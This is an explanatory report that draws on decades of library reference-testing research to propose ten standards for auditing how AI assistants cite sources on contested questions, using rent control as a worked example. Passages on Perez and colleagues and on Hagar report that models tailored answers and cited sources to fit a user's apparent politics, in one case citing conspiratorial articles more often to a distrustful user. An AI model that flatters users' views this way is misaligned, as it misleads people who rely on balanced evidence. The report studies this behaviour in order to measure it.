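A library's written rules don't show how well its staff answer questions, and people who know they are being tested tend to try harder. So since the late 1960s, researchers have used unobtrusive tests, in which staff don't know that a question comes from an evaluator. Librarians argued for decades about what the scores meant, and much of that argument applies to tests of AI assistants.

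### Disguised questioners and the 55% rule

In 1971, Terence Crowley and Thomas Childers published the first two studies to test reference work from outside. People posing as ordinary users put factual questions to public libraries, often by phone, and the researchers marked the answers. The libraries answered 36% of Crowley's questions correctly and 54% of Childers's. Some of Crowley's questions were about current events, and staff could answer these only from up-to-date sources.

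*Accurate Answers to Reference Queries May Be Provided Less Frequently Than Expected* (Tewell, 2010) appraises the best-known study, by Peter Hernon and Charles McClure. Library students asked 15 prepared questions at each of 26 public and academic libraries that received US government publications. All the questions could be answered from those publications. Staff answered 241 of the 390 correctly, or 62%. In about two-thirds of the failures, staff gave wrong information. In most of the others, they said they didn't know and offered no further help, or wrongly said that the library had no suitable source.

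Hernon and McClure combined this result with earlier ones, which were mostly lower, and in 1986 announced a "55 percent rule" for factual and bibliographic questions (a bibliographic question asks for a publication's details or where to find it). Black and Krawczyk report in *Brief Intervention to Change Students' Attitudes Regarding Library Research* that a 1983 study in Maryland had also found 55%. Hernon and McClure asked whether reference desks should keep getting so much staff and money if trained professionals did no better.

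The scores also depended on the marking. Some researchers gave credit for sending the person somewhere likely to have the answer, which could raise a typical score to as much as 75%. The Maryland researchers ranked a wrong answer above no help at all, while a later study at Illinois State University ranked wrong answers last. The Illinois ranking makes more sense for someone like the voter. If the librarian says she doesn't know what happened to rents in another city, he can keep looking, but if she gives him a wrong figure, he will probably stop.

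### Why the score depends on the questions

Andrew Hubbertz made the most damaging criticism of the 55% rule in 2005. According to *Alternatives to Deception* (2008), a Princeton librarian's blog post, he pointed out that researchers usually dropped questions that nearly every library or almost no library could answer. Such questions don't help separate good libraries from bad ones, but without them the average is bound to fall in the middle.

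Suppose a library gets 100 questions. It correctly answers 98% of the 60 easy ones, 55% of the 30 harder ones and 10% of the 10 hardest, so about 76 people get a right answer. A researcher who tests the library only on the middle group will report 55% accuracy.

Results from different studies support Hubbertz. The first three rows of the table come from Agosto and Anderton. They made the phone calls about Valentine's Day and similar matters themselves and reviewed the other work. The last two rows come from Tewell's appraisal and the Princeton post.

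| Questions | Libraries | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Easy facts, such as what a nautical mile is | Rural public libraries | 81% |
| Five simple facts, such as the date of Valentine's Day | 25 large North American public systems | 94% |
| Topics in the news, such as whether a petrol additive is legal | 21 Canadian public libraries | 34% |
| Facts and publications from the US government | 26 public and academic libraries | 62% |
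| Questions that real users asked by chat | University of Maryland | 92% |

The last row is the only one based on questions from real users. Julie Arnold and Neal Kaske checked 419 questions in the transcripts of Maryland's chat service. About 41% concerned the library's policies and procedures, which staff should know well, and only 3% were research questions. The 92% is therefore a good sign for students who want to know how to renew a book, but it is little evidence of how well the staff would answer a question about rent control.

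Hubbertz also objected that libraries in the same study had often received different questions, so their scores couldn't even show which library was better. He called the published results "for practical purposes, nearly worthless".

Most test questions also had one factual answer, unlike most real questions. *Unobtrusive Studies and the Quality of Academic Library Reference Services* (Whitlatch, 1989) reported on 256 questions that people had asked at five academic libraries in northern California. Only 11% were factual and 18% bibliographic. The other 71% were requests for material on a subject or for help in using reference sources, which is roughly what the voter wants.

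Success on one type of question doesn't necessarily mean success on another. In Whitlatch's survey, 79% of people with factual questions found everything they needed, compared with 63% of those with subject questions. If finding some of what they needed also counts as success, subject questions did better, at 96% to 89%. Someone who asks for a city's population either gets it or doesn't, but someone who asks about rent control may leave with two useful articles out of the five he hoped for. Hernon and McClure's rule covered only factual and bibliographic questions, but many people applied it to reference work as a whole.

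Accuracy is also only part of what users want. Joan Durrance proposed asking instead whether the person would go back to the same librarian, the measure that the Library Visit Study later used. In her 1989 study, between 60% and 64% would. In *Maybe the 55 Percent Rule Doesn't Tell the Whole Story*, Jardine (1995) surveyed users at the University at Albany, and 99 out of 100 said they would return. The two results are hard to compare because the Albany librarians knew about the survey and only people who had just received help took part.

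People can also be satisfied with a wrong answer. In one test from 1987, disguised questioners got correct answers 75% of the time but were satisfied 90% of the time. This gap would probably be wider on a contested question, because the voter can judge whether the librarian was patient but wouldn't notice that she had left out half the literature unless he already knew it.

Hubbertz still saw a use for unobtrusive tests. If every service gets the same questions, and enough of them, the test can show which service handles those questions better. A library could compare its phone line with its desk, or last year's staff training with this year's. But it can't use the score to estimate how often it serves its real users well unless the test questions match what those users ask.

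*Alternatives to Deception* also objects to the method on moral grounds, because fake questions deceive librarians and take up time that real users need. It recommends studying transcripts or observing staff openly instead. The objection is reasonable when the test subjects are people, but it has little force against testing an AI assistant, which can answer a researcher without keeping anyone else waiting.

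### The same problem in AI benchmarks

Makers of AI benchmarks often drop questions that every model answers correctly, for the same reason that library researchers did. Some go further and reject any question that current models can answer. The resulting tests are good for ranking models, but a score of 50% on one doesn't mean that half of a model's ordinary answers are wrong.

Tests of how assistants choose sources have this problem too. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 18% of answers cited sources linked to the Russian state, but that figure depends on the mix of neutral and slanted questions the researchers wrote. With only neutral questions, they would have reported a little over 10%. Neither figure estimates the rate for real users unless their questions have the same mix.

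Many benchmarks also favor questions with one right answer, as the older tests did. A model that does well on these may still be poor at choosing sources. In the NewsBench evaluation, for example, the model with the best sources gave fewer error-free answers than one with worse sources. A benchmark also rewards guessing if it gives a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". The Maryland researchers made roughly this mistake in their scoring.

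The best remedy is to start from real questions, as Arnold and Kaske did. Developers have enormous numbers of them, and outsiders can sometimes get a smaller set, such as the conversations that users donated to Amani and colleagues. Donors may not be typical users, and they may hold back their political conversations. Still, researchers could sort the donated questions by type and weight their test scores by how common each type is.

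### Tests that change only the asker

A paired test avoids much of Hubbertz's objection. The researcher sends the same question twice and changes only who seems to be asking, usually by changing the name. The question is equally hard both times, so a consistent difference in the answers must come from the change in asker. Individual pairs can also differ by chance, so the researcher needs many of them.

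*Are virtual reference services color blind?* (Shachaf and Horowitz, 2006) applied this method to email reference. *Virtual Racism Rears its Head* (Furlan, 2007) reports that Shachaf and Horowitz sent 138 emails to 23 American research libraries under six names: Latoya Johnson, Rosa Manuz, Chang Su, Mary Anderson, Ahmed Ibrahim and Moshe Cohen. They asked five types of question, such as the population of a city or the origin of a sports team's name. Replies to Moshe took less than a day on average, while replies to Ahmed took three and a half days. Librarians also wrote much longer replies to Mary and Moshe than to the others. Shachaf and Horowitz concluded that librarians gave African Americans and Arabs worse service than the other groups.

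The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Only 23 emails were sent under each name. The slowest replies to Ahmed and Latoya took 18 days, and one reply that slow would add at least three-quarters of a day to a name's average. Some emails also arrived at weekends. According to Furlan's description, each name was used in a different week, so a busy week at the libraries could have looked like prejudice against the name used that week.

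Later studies had mixed results. Shachaf, Oltmann and Horowitz (2008), in *Service Equality in Virtual Reference*, examined 676 queries and found no significant differences between groups. In 2021, Hamer sent 144 emails to 24 academic libraries in England, again under six names. Emails signed with the Black African name, Ebunoluwa Nweke, were the least likely to get an answer. Those signed Zhao Jinghua got the best service overall, although librarians often reversed the name.

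Goldstein (2022), in *Uneven Adherence to Professional Guidelines and Potential Ethnic Bias in Service Provision*, considers Hamer's claim of bias premature because the sample was small. A rough calculation supports this. With 24 emails per name and about half of them answered, the response rates for two names would have to differ by about 28 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The study would probably have missed a real gap of 10 points, which would matter a great deal to the people affected.

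The largest audit is also the most reassuring. Vladoiu, Fichman and Liu (2023), in *Gender and racial bias in email reference services*, sent 1,960 emails to 505 American academic and public libraries under names suggesting black or white men or women. Service was largely equal, though at times librarians favoured the white woman, and academic librarians also favoured the black man. If the emails were split evenly among the four identities, a gap of about 6 percentage points in the share answered would have been statistically significant. On this evidence, large differences by name are probably uncommon in American email reference, though none of these studies used questions that might lead a librarian to make assumptions about the person's politics.

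### A name test on three open models

Wang, Clark and Peña (2026), in *Equitable Intelligence in Practice*, ran a similar test on Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Ministral 8B, three small AI models from 2024 that a library could run on its own computers. They told each model to act as a "helpful, respectful, and honest librarian" and gave it emails, varying the sender's name across two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Half of the emails asked academic questions much like those in the 2006 audit, and the other half asked for practical help, such as how to upload a CV or recover an email password. Each model wrote 2,500 replies to each kind of email.

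Wang and colleagues then trained simple programs to guess the sender's sex or race from the words in the reply. If a model writes differently to different groups, the programs should guess better than chance. The researchers removed titles such as "Mr." and "Ms.", then had the programs use the 50 most frequent content words.

The programs did not guess race significantly better than chance. The best was right about 20% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing among six groups. They could guess sex better than chance only from Llama's academic replies, where one program was right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The main clue was the greeting. Llama opened with "Dear" and the person's name in 66% of replies to women and 48% of replies to men.

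This is a good result for the models, but it covers only their choice of common words. Wang and colleagues say they didn't measure accuracy or the quality of the sources. Their method would probably also miss differences in sources, because the title of a particular book would rarely be among the 50 most frequent words. Two replies about rent control could both often use words like "rent", "housing" and "study" while one recommended the landlords' report and the other the tenants' pamphlet.

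A name may also be too weak a signal. Wang and colleagues cite research in which language models described African Americans favorably when race was mentioned openly, but matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. The emails in their own test were all in standard English, so a model that treats users differently by dialect could still have passed.

### Chatbots on real library questions

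Two librarians at Rider University in New Jersey, Whitfield and Yang, took 28 questions that users had sent to the library's chat service between July 2023 and May 2024 and gave them to four chatbots. They rated each reply out of 10 for accuracy, relevance, friendliness and instructiveness (how well it taught the user to find things). Shen (2026), in *Popular GenAI Chatbots Vary in Capabilities to Answer Academic Reference Questions*, gives the totals, out of a possible 1,120 points:

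| Chatbot | Points | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 592 | 53% |
| ChatGPT 4.0 | 542 | 48% |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 502 | 45% |
| Copilot | 433 | 39% |

The separate ratings are more informative than the totals. The chatbots didn't differ significantly in accuracy or instructiveness, only in relevance and friendliness, so Gemini's lead in the totals doesn't show that it was more often right. Copilot came last overall but was among the best for friendliness.

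Shen judged the study sound in most respects, and its use of real questions answers the main complaint about the older library tests. But the two raters worked at the library's reference service and knew which chatbot had written each reply, so their opinions of the chatbots, or of being compared with them, could have affected the scores. The test also ended after the first reply, which rules out anything like a reference interview. The paper doesn't give the date of the test, which matters because these products change every few months. All four chatbots have since been replaced by much stronger ones, so the scores shouldn't guide a library's decision today.

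### Whether an assistant changes its sources for different users

For contested questions, the most useful paired test would vary the user's politics. An assistant often has clues to these. A user may mention that he is a landlord or a union member, and if memory is on, the assistant may still have that fact weeks later. ChatGPT can use such facts when it searches, so a landlord and a tenant who typed the same question about rent control could set off different searches.

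There is some evidence that models adjust their conclusions to suit the user. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic put a short biography of the user before political questions, and the models tended to choose the answer that person would like. Those models are obsolete, but the more recent experiments on framing also found that models leaned slightly towards views a user only hinted at. These experiments don't show whether an assistant also picks different sources for a conservative and a progressive, or whether memory makes this worse.

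A researcher could test this with three sets of new accounts. The first set would hold no information about the user. In the second, users would have mentioned renting a flat and voting for the left, and in the third, renting out a flat and voting for the right. Each user would ask, "Is rent control a good policy?", once with memory on and once with it off.

As in a test of wording, the researcher would have to ask the question many times from each type of account. Chen and Koudas found that the source lists for repeats of the same question overlapped by about 15%. If a tenant's list and a landlord's list overlap by about that much, the assistant is probably treating the two users alike, but if they overlap by only 5%, it probably isn't. The researcher should also compare which positions the sources support, since two lists can have no page in common and still be equally balanced.

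Some differences between the answers would be fine. If the landlord asks how the measure would affect him, he needs the rules for owners, and the tenant needs the rules for tenants. But the studies that found a fall in construction are the same for both, and an assistant that shows them only to the landlord is telling each of them what he already thinks. The voter could run a rough version of the test by switching memory off and asking again, but answers vary so much between runs that he couldn't tell from two of them whether his politics had made the difference.

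## Proposed standards for citing sources on contested questions

A paired test can show that an assistant gives a landlord and a tenant different sources, but someone has to decide how much difference is acceptable. Someone also has to set limits for broken links, missing dates and one-sided lists. Several organizations have described good citation or built ways to measure it, but none of their schemes covers everything the voter needs. The ten standards below are this reference's proposal, and no organization has adopted them. An outsider can check whether an assistant meets them without seeing its code or logs.

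### Existing standards and audits

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which grew out of the broadcasters' test of news answers, is the closest thing to a written standard. Its sourcing checklist calls for an assistant to support every key claim with a source that contains the information and is reasonably easy to open, with any partisan ties disclosed. The toolkit also lists 14 ways sourcing goes wrong. In one example, Copilot wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC page from 2006. However, the toolkit sets no pass marks, and words like "appropriate" leave a lot to the evaluator's judgment.

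DeepTRACE, by Venkit and colleagues, is the audit closest to these standards. It defines eight measures with formulas and grades each result as acceptable, borderline or problematic. For example, citation accuracy is acceptable at 90% or above and problematic below 50%, and one-sided answers are acceptable if they make up less than 20% of answers to debate questions. DeepTRACE doesn't check dates, how an answer describes its sources, or whether the answer changes depending on who asks.

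Other efforts mainly serve publishers and advertisers. COUNTER's *Synthesis Reporting from AI workshop* (2026) describes a plan by two standards bodies that work with libraries and publishers. NISO will define the minimum information about origins that AI systems should pass on with scholarly material, and COUNTER will work out how to count the material's use. Tobitt's *SPUR publishes ‘common language’ for tracking AI use of publisher content* (2026) reports on a similar plan, from a coalition that includes the Guardian and the BBC, that could help publishers negotiate payment. PPC Land's *Only 16% of brands track AI visibility as IAB sets measurement standard* reports that, according to an advertising industry framework, there is no agreed standard even for what counts as a citation. This work could still benefit readers, because a full record of the pages behind an answer would let an auditor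 find the ones the assistant used but didn't cite.

### The ten standards

| Standard | Test | Pass mark | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Every cited document exists and opens | Open each link by hand | 99% open, or stop at a paywall the answer mentions | Link to home pages, which nearly always open |
| 2. Each citation supports its sentence | Compare the sentence with the cited page | 90% of citations | Write vague sentences that almost any page supports |
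| 3. Claims that need a source have one that fully supports them | List the claims first, then check their citations | 90% of claims | Leave out claims that are hard to source |
| 4. The answer cites an organization's own document for what it said | Trace each attributed statement to its origin | 90% of attributed statements | Stop naming who said what |
| 5. Dates appear where they matter | Look for a date beside each poll, count and law | 90% of time-sensitive claims | Give the date of the web page, not of the data |
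| 6. On open and value questions, each main position has a source from its own advocates | Ask people who hold the position whether the source states their case | Two-thirds accept it, for every position | Cite a good advocate but give the argument half a line |
| 7. On settled questions, the answer states where the evidence lies | Compare it with a published count of studies or experts | Every settled point | Present a settled point as open |
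| 8. The answer describes similar sources in similar terms | List the facts and verbs it attaches to each | The same kinds of facts and equally neutral verbs | Describe no source at all |
| 9. Core sources stay when the wording or the asker's politics changes | Compare the changes with those between repeats of one question | Source overlap falls by at most 0.05, and no core source drops out | Cite the same few safe pages every time |
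| 10. The answer names important sources the assistant couldn't open and discloses commercial ties | Ask about subjects whose main sources block the assistant, and check cited sites against announced deals | Every known case | Put the same general notice on every answer |

The pass marks are judgments rather than research findings. Several follow DeepTRACE's 90% threshold, which its developers expect to rise as systems improve. This threshold is already demanding, since even Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 77% for supported citations in Onweller and colleagues' tests.

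At least 99% of the links an AI assistant cites should open, because a librarian gives people documents they can read. The threshold is 99% because Rao and colleagues used a simple link checker to bring confirmed broken links below 1%. Auditors should open the pages by hand, since software often can't. Allaham and Diakopoulos couldn't fetch 16.2% of the sources in their audit, and DeepTRACE's page-reading software failed on about 15% of links.

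Two of the standards are citation precision, which measures whether citations support their claims, and citation recall, which measures whether claims have sources. Both follow the librarians' rule of always citing the source. An assistant that leaves out the tenants' case to improve its scores on these two standards will fail the standard on positions.

Citing an organization's own document follows the librarian's habit of sending people to the original when they want to know what it contains. The toolkit has several examples of assistants getting this wrong. In one, Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with a finding about forest fires that came from a researcher at Imperial College London. On rent control, a link to the Clark Center's poll would let the voter see that the economists had judged a narrower statement than the one Fortune reported. If the original isn't available, the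 assistant can cite a news report and say that the account is second-hand.

The standard on dates comes from RUSA's business guidelines. The date cited must be the date of the data, because a page updated yesterday may still rely on a 2012 poll.

The standard on advocates is based on Article II of the Library Bill of Rights, but someone has to decide which positions are the main ones. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, chose one common survey question for each issue and used people's answers to define the sides. An evaluator could do the same for rent control, and should fix the list of positions before reading any of the assistant's answers. The evaluator should also decide in advance which points are settled, because an assistant could otherwise call everything open to avoid the standard on evidence, which is based on librarians' promise of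 accurate responses.

The standard of describing similar sources in similar terms is based on ALA's rule against prejudicial labels. An assistant could meet this standard by describing no sources, so the evaluator should also require it to state each advocate's position. The standard on wording and politics is based on the librarian's duty to serve people equally whatever their views, and on ALA's advice to keep non-personalized search available.

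The last standard combines two habits of librarians, who tell people when better information may exist elsewhere and disclose conflicts of interest. A reader can't notice a missing source in a single answer. The Icelandic system described in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* never cited the public broadcaster RÚV, the country's most widely used news source, in 287 web-search answers. An outsider can't see every page an assistant failed to open, but many publishers have a public file listing the crawlers they refuse, so an evaluator can choose questions where the most important source is known to block the assistant.

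### Measuring source overlap

Source overlap measures how similar two answers' lists of sources are:

Source overlap = sources that appear in both answers ÷ all distinct sources in the two answers

Suppose two answers about rent control each cite eight sources and share three of them. Together they cite 8 + 8 − 3 = 13 distinct sources, so their overlap, called Jaccard similarity, is 3 ÷ 13, or about 0.23. The measure ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists.

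An evaluator testing whether an assistant answers users differently because of their politics first needs a baseline from repeating one question, because answers can vary even when the question stays the same. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) put the same consumer questions to four assistants up to ten times each and compared answers given within 24 hours. The average overlap between answers from the same assistant was 0.23 for ChatGPT, 0.28 for Perplexity, 0.32 for Google AI Mode and 0.51 for Gemini. If a landlord and a tenant asked ChatGPT the same question, an overlap of 0.23 between their answers would not by itself show that it treated them differently.

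The baseline has to come from the same assistant and the same question. In the tests by Schulte and colleagues, scores were above 0.8 for some questions and below 0.2 for others. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), which counted shared websites, found about 0.30 for Gemini and 0.50 for Perplexity, reversing even the order of the two assistants.

Rewording tests are just as hard to interpret without a baseline. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) reports that the cited websites changed every time researchers reworded a question. Average overlap was 0.13 for one Gemini model and 0.30 for another. The second figure is close to the overlap that *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* found for Gemini when the wording stayed the same. Ordinary variation could therefore explain the whole result, but the models and questions differed, so the comparison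 doesn't prove that rewording had no effect.

Overlap also falls when one list is longer than the other. If a short answer cites three sources and a long one cites the same three plus nine more, the overlap is 3 ÷ 12, or 0.25. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) checks for this by dividing the number of shared sources by the length of the shorter list, which here gives 3 ÷ 3, or 1. This second measure averaged 0.021 across the four AI search engines it compared, so the engines were in fact citing different pages.

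The test doesn't work when the baseline is close to zero. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) reports ten runs of a single prompt in which the median overlap between two reports' citations was just over 0.01. A score that low can't fall by 0.05, so the system would pass however it treated its users. If the baseline is below 0.10, the evaluator should count websites instead of pages. If the baseline for websites is also too low, the evaluator should mark the overlap test as unusable rather than passed.

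Overlap gives every source equal weight, so the standard also protects core sources, which are those that appear in at least 10 of 20 answers to the neutral question. A core source counts as dropped if it appears in fewer than five of 20 answers to another version of the question. A source with a 50% chance of appearing in each answer would fall that low by luck less than 1% of the time.

Each rewording has to keep the meaning of the original question. "Is rent control a good idea?" is a fair rewording of the voter's question, but "evidence that rent control fails" is a different request and should return different sources.

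Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, tested how information about a user's politics affects an assistant's answers. Six recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, every model received the same ten search results. In some trials the model also received a one-line memory about the user, and Hagar compared each of these answers with one from a matching trial without a memory.

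When the memory identified the user as a Republican, the first three cited sources shifted right, equivalent to swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in about one answer in five. A memory identifying the user as a Democrat had a smaller effect that could have been chance, perhaps because the sources already leaned left. A control memory about a houseplant made no detectable difference, which rules out the possibility that any memory at all would change the sources.

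Another memory described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about election integrity problems. It raised the share of answers citing an article with a false or conspiratorial claim by 6.3 percentage points, but the models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5's share rose from 24% to 54%, while the three OpenAI models never cited such an article. The user who got these links more often was also the one most likely to believe them, even though citing an article isn't the same as endorsing it.

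The strongest effect came from memories that the user liked a particular publisher, which made that publisher 33 to 39 points more likely to be among the first three sources. The proposed standard doesn't count this as a failure, because someone who likes a newspaper may well want to see it. That reasoning doesn't extend to a memory that the user is a Republican, since being a Republican isn't a request for different evidence.

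Source overlap would probably miss a shift as small as the Republican one, so an evaluator should also report what share of the sources supports each side in each version of the question. Hagar held the search results fixed, but a live assistant may use a memory when it writes its searches, so the effect in a real product could be larger.

### One answer scored in full

Suppose an assistant answers "Is rent control a good policy?" with 20 claims that need a source. Its 18 citations lead to eight documents. Twelve claims are fully supported, one of them by two citations, which makes 13 supporting citations. Five claims have one citation each, to a page that doesn't support them. The last three have no citation. The table scores this invented answer, with other invented counts added where the standards require them.

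| Standard | Arithmetic | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Documents open | 7 ÷ 8 = 87.5% | 99% | Fail |
| 2. Citations support their sentences | 13 ÷ 18 = 72.2% | 90% | Fail |
| 3. Claims are fully supported | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% | 90% | Fail |
| 4. Statements cite the organization that made them | 4 ÷ 4 = 100% | 90% | Pass |
| 5. Time-sensitive claims have dates | 5 ÷ 6 = 83.3% | 90% | Fail |
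| 6. Holders of each position accept its source | Sitting tenants first: 8 ÷ 10 = 80%. Newcomers first: 4 ÷ 10 = 40% | 66.7% for each | Fail |
| 7. Settled points state where the evidence lies | 2 ÷ 2 = 100% | 100% | Pass |
| 8. Descriptions match | 3 of 3 features match for the landlords' and tenants' reports | All | Pass |
| 9. Core sources stay | Baseline 0.23, lowest other version 0.20: 0.23 − 0.20 = 0.03. Rarest core source: 9 ÷ 20 = 45% | At most 0.05, and at least 25% | Pass |
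| 10. Disclosures | 0 ÷ 2 = 0% | 100% | Fail |

The answer passes four standards and fails six. Two of the five failed citations lead to the document that doesn't open, a page on the city's website. An auditor who left out unreadable pages, as DeepTRACE does, would report 81% (13 ÷ 16) instead of 72%. Counting every claim that has a citation would give an even higher figure of 85%, or 17 (12 + 5) of the 20 claims.

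The answer gives the number of building permits without a date. The newcomers' case fails because its only source is a news story that mentions it in passing. The answer also doesn't disclose that the city's main newspaper blocks the assistant, or that a national newspaper it cites has a licensing deal with the assistant's developer.

The evaluator should publish all ten results rather than an average, because a good score for descriptions doesn't make up for an unsupported claim.

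One answer is also weak evidence about the assistant that wrote it. If 85% of an assistant's citations are correct, about one in eight sets of 18 citations would still contain 13 or fewer correct ones. A fair audit would need dozens of questions, including some with the political sides reversed.

### Who should judge

Librarians are well suited to judge attribution, dates and descriptions, because they are trained to do this for readers. They shouldn't know which assistant wrote the answer they are judging. However, their own record on citing sources is imperfect, which is a reason for modesty.

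People agree fairly well on whether a page supports a sentence. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two people labelled 49 claims and agreed on 87.8%. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), judges saw the exact passage meant to support each medical claim, and two people agreed on 64 of 70 (91%). An assistant that quotes the supporting passage may therefore make its citations easier to judge.

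Experts agree much less about whether a claim is true than about source types or neutrality. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, Wilde and colleagues' experts scored 0.83 when sorting sources into types, 0.72 when judging neutrality and only 0.39 when checking facts. Most of the factual disagreements were about how strictly to read a claim, such as whether "most states" held a certain view. So the proposed standards are mostly about whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true.

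Models can judge thousands of citations cheaply, sometimes well. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a model's judgments of citation failures agreed closely with the majority of three human judges, at 0.79 to 0.88 on a similar scale. But DeepTRACE's model judge had a correlation of only 0.62 with human judgments of support. Models also differ in strictness. In the audit with the 49 claims, GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one of the human judges had accepted.

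Using several models doesn't necessarily help. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found that three model judges agreed with one another far more than three people did about how comprehensive a legal answer was. Each model matched the people's average score only weakly, and the paper concludes that "reliability is not validity". But the people barely agreed among themselves, so their average was a poor standard for the models to match. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) also argues against a majority vote of models, and recommends checking the models against human-labelled examples.

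A model can still catch human mistakes. A senior fact-checker working with Wilde and colleagues reviewed more than 200 claims that the experts had called true and the model had called false. In 60% of them, the model was right or had found a real ambiguity. It makes sense for a model to judge every citation and for two librarians to judge a random sample, including some that the model accepted.

Only people who hold a position can judge whether a source states it well. The study by Stray and colleagues suggests that political opponents can usefully judge AI answers. In it, 7,434 Americans rated answers to 20 value questions on topics such as gun control and taxing the wealthy. Answers that gave each side one short paragraph scored 0.68 out of 1 with the more conservative side and 0.69 with the more liberal side, while GPT-5.4's ordinary answers scored 0.60 and 0.72.

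The raters judged whole answers rather than individual sources. Their ratings of fairness, bias and approval also rose and fell together, so partisans who are asked whether a description is fair may mostly be saying whether they liked the answer. Some object to hearing the other side at all, like the rater who wrote that there were "not two sides" to school vouchers. Partisans should therefore judge only whether the source for their own side makes its case well. Someone who puts sitting tenants first, for example, should judge the tenants' source but have no veto over the source that argues for newcomers.

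The evaluator should publish the judges' disagreement along with the score, whoever the judges are. Suppose two librarians separately check the 18 citations in the invented answer. Both accept 12, both reject 3, and they disagree about the other 3. A third librarian then accepts one of the disputed citations and rejects two, bringing the total accepted to 13. The evaluator should report 72%, with a range from 12 ÷ 18 (67%) if every disputed citation fails to 15 ÷ 18 (83%) if every one passes. For partisan judges, the evaluator should report each side's score, because an average of 60% could come from 90% approval by tenants and 30% by landlords.

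### When the standards conflict

Covering every main position makes an answer longer, and the voter may want something he can read in a minute. If the answer needs to be shorter, the assistant should cut claims before it cuts a position. The invented answer could lose several of its 20 claims, such as the history of the city's earlier rent laws, to make room for a proper source on newcomers. The two-paragraph answers in the study by Stray and colleagues suggest that covering the main positions needn't take much space. On average, they lost less than 10% in approval compared with answers that took only the reader's side.

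A voter may not be able to read the best source for a claim. The toolkit counts paywalled and foreign-language pages as sourcing failures, but an organization's own report may be both. The assistant should cite the original and add a free summary if one exists, as it does for Kholodilin's review.

A stable list of sources can also become outdated. An assistant that always cites the same four studies will pass the test for wording and politics but may miss a new city report. The evaluator should compare answers from the same few days, so that an assistant doesn't lose points for updating its sources. The test should also include only questions that a landlord and a tenant would want answered in the same way.

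The hardest conflict is between citing an advocate for each position and stating where the evidence lies. Which one applies depends on whether the point is settled, and each side has a reason to call its own strongest point settled and its opponent's open. If the partisan judges had to agree before a point counted as settled, a few determined people could keep any question open. The evaluator should instead rely on a published count of studies or a poll of experts, and explain the choice so that others can challenge it. For rent control, the fall in controlled rents would then count as settled, while the effect of exempting new buildings would remain open.
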